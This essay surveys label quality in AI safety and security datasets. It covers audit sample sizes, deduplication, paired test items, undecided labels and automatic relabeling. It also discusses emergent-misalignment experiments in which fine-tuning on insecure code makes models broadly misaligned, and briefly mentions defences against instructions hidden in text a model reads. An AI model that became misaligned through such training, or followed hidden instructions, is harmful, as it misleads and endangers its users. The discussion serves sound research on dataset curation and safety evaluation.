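Misalignment of this kind is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned from insecure code and suppressed the misalignment completely by training it on 200 benign examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which alternated harmful and harmless training, 40 examples greatly reduced it. Good examples mixed in with the bad ones may protect a model in a similar way.

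### "Secure" examples that are not secure

The experiments on emergent misalignment are most relevant to examples that present vulnerable code as secure. Static analysers flagged 12.7% of the "secure" programs in the training set for Localized Preference Optimization, and the audit of SecureCode found that seven of 1,412 examples still had the original flaw. Such an example is much like those of Betley and colleagues, because a user asks for help and receives vulnerable code without a warning. It is less like the educational control, in which the request explained why the code was insecure.

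But both shares are far below the levels at which Ouyang and colleagues saw any effect on moral alignment, and the rest of the examples show an assistant trying to write secure code. Errors at this rate seem unlikely to cause broad misalignment.

The comparison is also weak because the experiments used deliberately insecure code. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier training answers came from a language model told to give bad ones, and may have carried traces of that instruction. By contrast, the flawed "secure" programs come from models that tried to write safe code and failed, and the flaws in mined data come mostly from programmers' honest mistakes. When Wang and colleagues trained on data that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

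Security fine-tuning also uses most vulnerable code differently from these experiments, in which models learned to imitate insecure answers. SafeCoder and similar methods train a model to avoid the version labelled vulnerable, so it learns to imitate vulnerable code only when that code is wrongly labelled "secure". The more predictable result of that error is more code with the same flaw.

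## Which curation practices carry over to alignment datasets?

Most practices that work for vulnerability data also suit alignment data, because they depend on random sampling and good records rather than anything specific to code. The main exception is running a program to settle a label, which has no equivalent for most judgements of harm or honesty. Both kinds of data can be cleaned automatically, but with alignment data it is much harder to tell whether the cleaning removed mistakes or differences of opinion.

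### Blind review of a random sample

The best audits of vulnerability data had two people independently judge a random sample and published how often they agreed. Raters can follow the same procedure for alignment data if they have a written definition of what counts as harmful or dishonest.

Several teams have adopted some of these practices. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark made of records of AI agents' actions, three graduate students independently labelled 50 unsafe records. On average, they matched the benchmark's label for the resulting harm 84.7% of the time, but its label for the type of failure only 67.3%. A model that scores 67% on the type of failure may be doing as well as trained people.

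The annotator for *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of whether assistants notice time-sensitive dangers, had to choose each label before seeing the recorded one. This prevents the recorded label from influencing the reviewer, but with only one annotator, the study can't measure how much reviewers differ. The study's two automated judges agreed on 96.6% of 986 responses, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

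*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, provisionally accepts a label when three language models agree on it, and experts then check a random 20% of these cases blind. This check can catch mistakes that all three models share. Many teams would have experts review only the cases where the models disagree, which would miss those mistakes.

### How many examples to check

The margin-of-error formula for auditing vulnerability labels works just as well for alignment data. The table gives the 95% margin in percentage points.

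| Error rate | 70 checked | 100 checked | 400 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±5.1 | ±4.3 | ±2.1 |
| 15% | ±8.4 | ±7.0 | ±3.5 |
| 50% | ±11.7 | ±9.8 | ±4.9 |

The formula is rough when errors are few. If reviewers find no errors in n examples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 4.3% for 70 examples and 0.75% for 400.

Comparing two datasets takes more work. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of examples needed from each dataset is about

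n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates to tell apart | Examples needed from each dataset |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 |

Samples of 50 to 100, as in most audits of vulnerability data, can therefore distinguish a terrible dataset from a mediocre one but can't separate two fairly good ones. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, needed 10.8 minutes of expert time for each record of an AI agent using software tools. At that pace, checking 900 examples from each of two datasets would take 324 hours. Both formulas assume independent errors, so the samples must be larger if a few careless raters produced most of the mistakes.

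A bigger sample doesn't make up for an unreliable judge. Song and colleagues had Gemini judge 1,490 random training pairs from HH-RLHF, which gave a margin of error of 1.8 points. That margin covers only sampling error, and the estimated error rate for the test pairs falls sharply if three models have to agree on each error. Human reviewers miss errors too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), one annotator, working blind, judged 41% of the labels wrong in part of the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard. Correcting for the errors the annotator had probably missed raised the estimate to 57%. Such a correction requires some examples whose correct labels are already known, which are scarce for judgements of harm.

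### Records, duplicates and splits

*VulValidate* keeps the source version, test input and logs behind each verdict so that others can check it. The equivalent record for a preference pair would include who rated it, when and under what instructions, and which models wrote the answers. These details are easy to save during collection but often impossible to recover later. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* could search for inconsistent raters only because its two datasets record who gave each rating. It compared near-identical items scored by the same person and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent.

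Some of these records are too sensitive to publish because they could identify raters. Others stay private by choice. For example, *Who Judges the Judges?* omits its judges' prompts and the rules for routing cases between them, so outsiders can't trace how an example got its label.

Removing exact duplicates before splitting works for text as it does for code, and is just as necessary. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in a dataset used to train the Olmo language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the preference dataset UltraFeedback overlaps with the truthfulness test TruthfulQA, and that the chat collection WildChat overlaps with safety evaluations.

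Comparing embeddings finds more paraphrases than the usual search for shared word sequences, but it also produces false matches. In *Soft Contamination*, only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were true duplicates, so automatically deleting matches at that threshold would also remove some distinct examples.

Vulnerability researchers split data by project to keep a detector from relying on patterns specific to one project. For alignment data, the equivalent of a project could be a task, a group of raters or the model that wrote the answers. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), which studies defences against instructions hidden in the text a model reads, grouped related examples before splitting 895 of them into 754 for training and 141 for testing. It also kept one whole task, editing, out of training.

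Splitting by date requires only that the dataset record dates, but published examples are harder to find. Such a split would be useful because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, a model's answers after training may differ from those the raters saw. Training on ratings of older models' answers and testing on ratings of newer models' answers would measure how much this difference matters.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

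A security fix produces two nearly identical functions without extra work, but somebody has to design most pairs for safety tests. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The developers paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. A program that looks for the word "bomb" would still classify both correctly. A stricter pair keeps the request the same and changes only the situation.

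*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examined six benchmarks of this kind, in which a model sees an image along with a request. In one pair of scenes, a user asks for the best camera settings for photographing moving trains, once from above a rail yard and once while standing on the track. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the track scene a higher probability of being unsafe (26.9% against 8.5%) but labelled both scenes safe. Another, LFM2.5-VL-3B, labelled the track scene unsafe. Without any safety instruction, both models gave the camera settings and neither mentioned the track.

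Even carefully designed pairs can leak the answer. In the chat part of the benchmark MSSBench, the unsafe images tended to be larger. A rule that classified an image as unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels had an accuracy of 82.3%, matching or beating six of seven commercial models. Barrios and Barrios then built a subset of 88 pairs balanced for size and other file properties, on which the rule did no better than chance. The other five benchmarks had no comparable leak through image files, although in HoliSafe the request alone was nearly enough to rank the scenes.

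Existing preference pairs are a poor substitute, because most of them don't contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers in 92,840 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 11.8% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The preference labels on the other pairs may still be correct, since raters chose the better of two answers, but a model trained on those pairs can learn to prefer a harmful answer over a worse one.

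### A label for unresolved cases

*VulValidate* left 22.3% of its labels undecided, and several alignment datasets also allow undecided labels. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), experts marked an agent's record "ambiguous" in three situations: the potential harm was minor or speculative, reasonable people could judge it differently, or the log ended before the outcome was clear. More evidence could settle only the last of these. *AgentAuditor* released strict and lenient versions of its benchmark instead of picking one answer.

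*Aegis2.0* (2025) has a "Needs Caution" label for such cases, but counted it as "safe" in every reported experiment. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which its developers assigned where two models disagreed, one that tended to label text safe and one that tended to label it unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe.

The choice between strict and loose mode greatly affects the scores. On English prompts from ToxicChat, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, but on Aegis it has 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The two benchmarks evidently have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The model's published average of 90.0 over seven benchmarks uses whichever mode scored higher on each one. With a single mode throughout, the average would be about 86, slightly below the 87.0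 of a competitor, PolyGuard. Developers therefore need to set a rule for scoring unresolved labels before they see the results.

### Small strict sets and large loose ones

In the studies of code-writing models, small, strictly selected datasets did at least as well as larger, noisier ones. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested whether cleaning also helps with preference data. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets and trained Llama3-8B on each result. In the most consistent method, six reward models score the quality of both answers in every pair. If more than half score the rejected answer higher, the method deletes the pair or flips its label. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave the trained model's answers.

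| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs deleted | Suspect pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Deleting suspect pairs helped on all four datasets, but flipping their labels made results much worse on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged examples in HelpSteer2 and found that many had vague prompts or simple greetings, which relabeling can't fix. Flipping also fails when both answers are harmful.

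The other methods were less dependable. Across all combinations of method and dataset, cleaning raised the average score in 22 cases and lowered it in 30. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20% to 30% of the data, but one of their filters lowered the score on UltraFeedback at every level from 10% to 40%. They report no control that deleted the same number of pairs at random, so some of the changes may come from having less data. Because a reward model did the scoring, the winning method may partly have taught the model to produce responses that reward models score highly.

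### Re-scoring old models

A corrected test set is more informative if its makers also re-score existing models on it, as *VulValidate* did with five detectors. This takes almost no extra work if developers have saved the models' answers. When Guo re-scored image classifiers on corrected ImageNet-Hard labels, the best model's accuracy changed by 1.0 point and models in the top ten moved by up to two places. After Song and colleagues fixed the confirmed errors in HH-RLHF's test set, the model they had trained on uncleaned data scored 69.18%, up from 68.45%.

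Corrections don't affect all models equally. *J-tau* (2026) fixed the scoring of tau-bench, in which AI agents use tools to help customers. The fix barely changed the scores of strong models but substantially lowered those of small ones such as Qwen3.5-4B, because the old scoring had given credit for some empty or malformed outputs.

### Tasks with a check that can be run

Nong and colleagues point out in their survey that an input overflowing a buffer proves the code is vulnerable. Nothing similar can prove that an answer is cruel or manipulative. Dishonesty is also hard to prove, because a false statement can be an innocent mistake.

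Tool use and factual claims with a definite source, such as a calendar date or a citation, are two kinds of alignment data that do allow such a check. If a user asks an agent to cancel a booking, for example, a program can inspect the database afterwards. The check can determine whether the agent did what the user asked or whether the claim is true, but not whether the agent should have obeyed or whether a true answer was misleading.

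Executable checks are also sometimes wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues compared the verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with those of three experts on 496 tasks and found that 92 of the benchmark verdicts (18.5%) were wrong. The combined error rate was 16% for the two benchmarks that rely mainly on fixed rules and 22% for the two that use a language model as judge. In one task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check required $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. In another, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent only transferred the user to a human. The agent passed because the check required the database to be unchanged.

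Rules at least give the same verdict each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran one of the model-judged benchmarks 23 times with the same agent, and the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, though some of that variation came from the agent itself. They then built their own benchmark, which checks the outcome with rules first and uses a model only for qualities such as tone. Its verdicts matched those of experts on 95.5% of 420 results, but the tasks were different, so the two benchmarks can't be compared directly.

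### Finding errors automatically

The most common automatic method for finding label errors is confident learning. It trains a model on part of a dataset, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags examples where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. It can miss many bad labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 40,000 scanned documents that people had reviewed, 11.8% of which had wrong or uncertain labels. Confident learning estimated the share at between 2% and 6%, and with its default settings it found less than a quarter of the bad labels.

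Checking a model's predictions on its own training data works even worse once it has memorised the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, use the model's gradients instead. A gradient lists how each of the model's weights would have to change to make a given label more likely. After memorisation these changes are tiny, but their pattern across the weights remains. If g(y) is an example's gradient with label y, the pattern is

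q(y) = |g(y)| / Σ |g(y)|

where the sum runs over all the weights examined. The method averages this pattern over all examples with the same label. For each example, it finds the other class *a* whose average is most similar and calculates the pattern again as if *a* were the label. Let m(y) measure how much better the pattern for label y fits class y than any other class. The method flags the example if m(*a*) > m(y). A photo of a cat labelled "dog" has a pattern that fits neither class well, but with the label "cat" it fits the other cats.

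On a set of small photos, 40% of them mislabelled by people, the method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for three older scores. On text, its average AUROC was only 0.72, although the other scores that used the same trained model did worse, at 0.53 to 0.58. The method finds obvious errors more easily than subtle ones. In a set with 100 classes, it caught 54% of the wrong labels from a different family of classes but only 28% of those that named a similar class. Many errors in safety data are probably subtle.

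Li, Fan and colleagues tested their method on image and ordinary text classification, not on safety data. It could in principle check "safe" and "unsafe" labels, but preference pairs would be harder because texts labeled "the first answer is better" don't form a class with anything in common.

Developers have used other automatic methods on safety data. Qwen3Guard's developers split their training data in half and used models trained on each half to correct labels in the other. In *Protect* (2025), a company's account of its safety classifiers, a larger model changed about 21% of the original labels. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used three language models from different companies to relabel data from nine safety datasets. We can't tell from the number of changed labels how many of the changes were right. Yeh and Li concede that without known correct answers they can't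 measure how many bad pairs a method misses or how many good ones it flags.

A safer use of the model is to pick which examples people should recheck. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two logic datasets, people relabel the examples that language models flag. For a new dataset, the paper recommends first checking on a small sample that the model rarely flags correct labels.

### The case against heavy cleaning

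One objection is that cleaners delete hard examples along with wrong ones. Guo found that 61% of the images misclassified by all 66 classifiers in one group had wrong labels, so deleting all of these images would also have removed many correctly labelled ones. Similarly, Song and colleagues deleted 8,344 flagged preference pairs without requiring a second model to confirm the errors, and that model had judged 4,969 of the pairs consistent.

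Rare topics are especially vulnerable because an unusual prompt has no similar examples to support its label. Song and colleagues therefore exempted the 1.5% of prompts most unlike the others, which left only 39 confirmed errors in place.

Cleaning can also erase minority views, since a real minority view and a set of mistakes can look the same in the labels. If a cleaner deletes every dissenting label, the remaining labels are unanimous, and a model trained on them learns more confidence than people's opinions support. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that differences between raters are often systematic rather than random. But it also raises the possibility that some labels reflect working conditions rather than the rater's values, so keeping every disagreement could also bias the dataset.

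The hardest objection to answer is that the cleaner may share blind spots with the model being trained. Guo used two vision-language models as judges, and they found errors in 4.0% of the labels in ImageNet-A, while a human annotator working blind found 10%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their judges and the models they tested may agree partly because language models have similar biases. If the cleaner and the model both misclassify a certain kind of answer as harmless, the cleaner will delete the human labels that would have corrected the model, and a test set cleaned in the same way will still show an improvement. People therefore need to check a random sample of the deletions, including those on which every model agreed.
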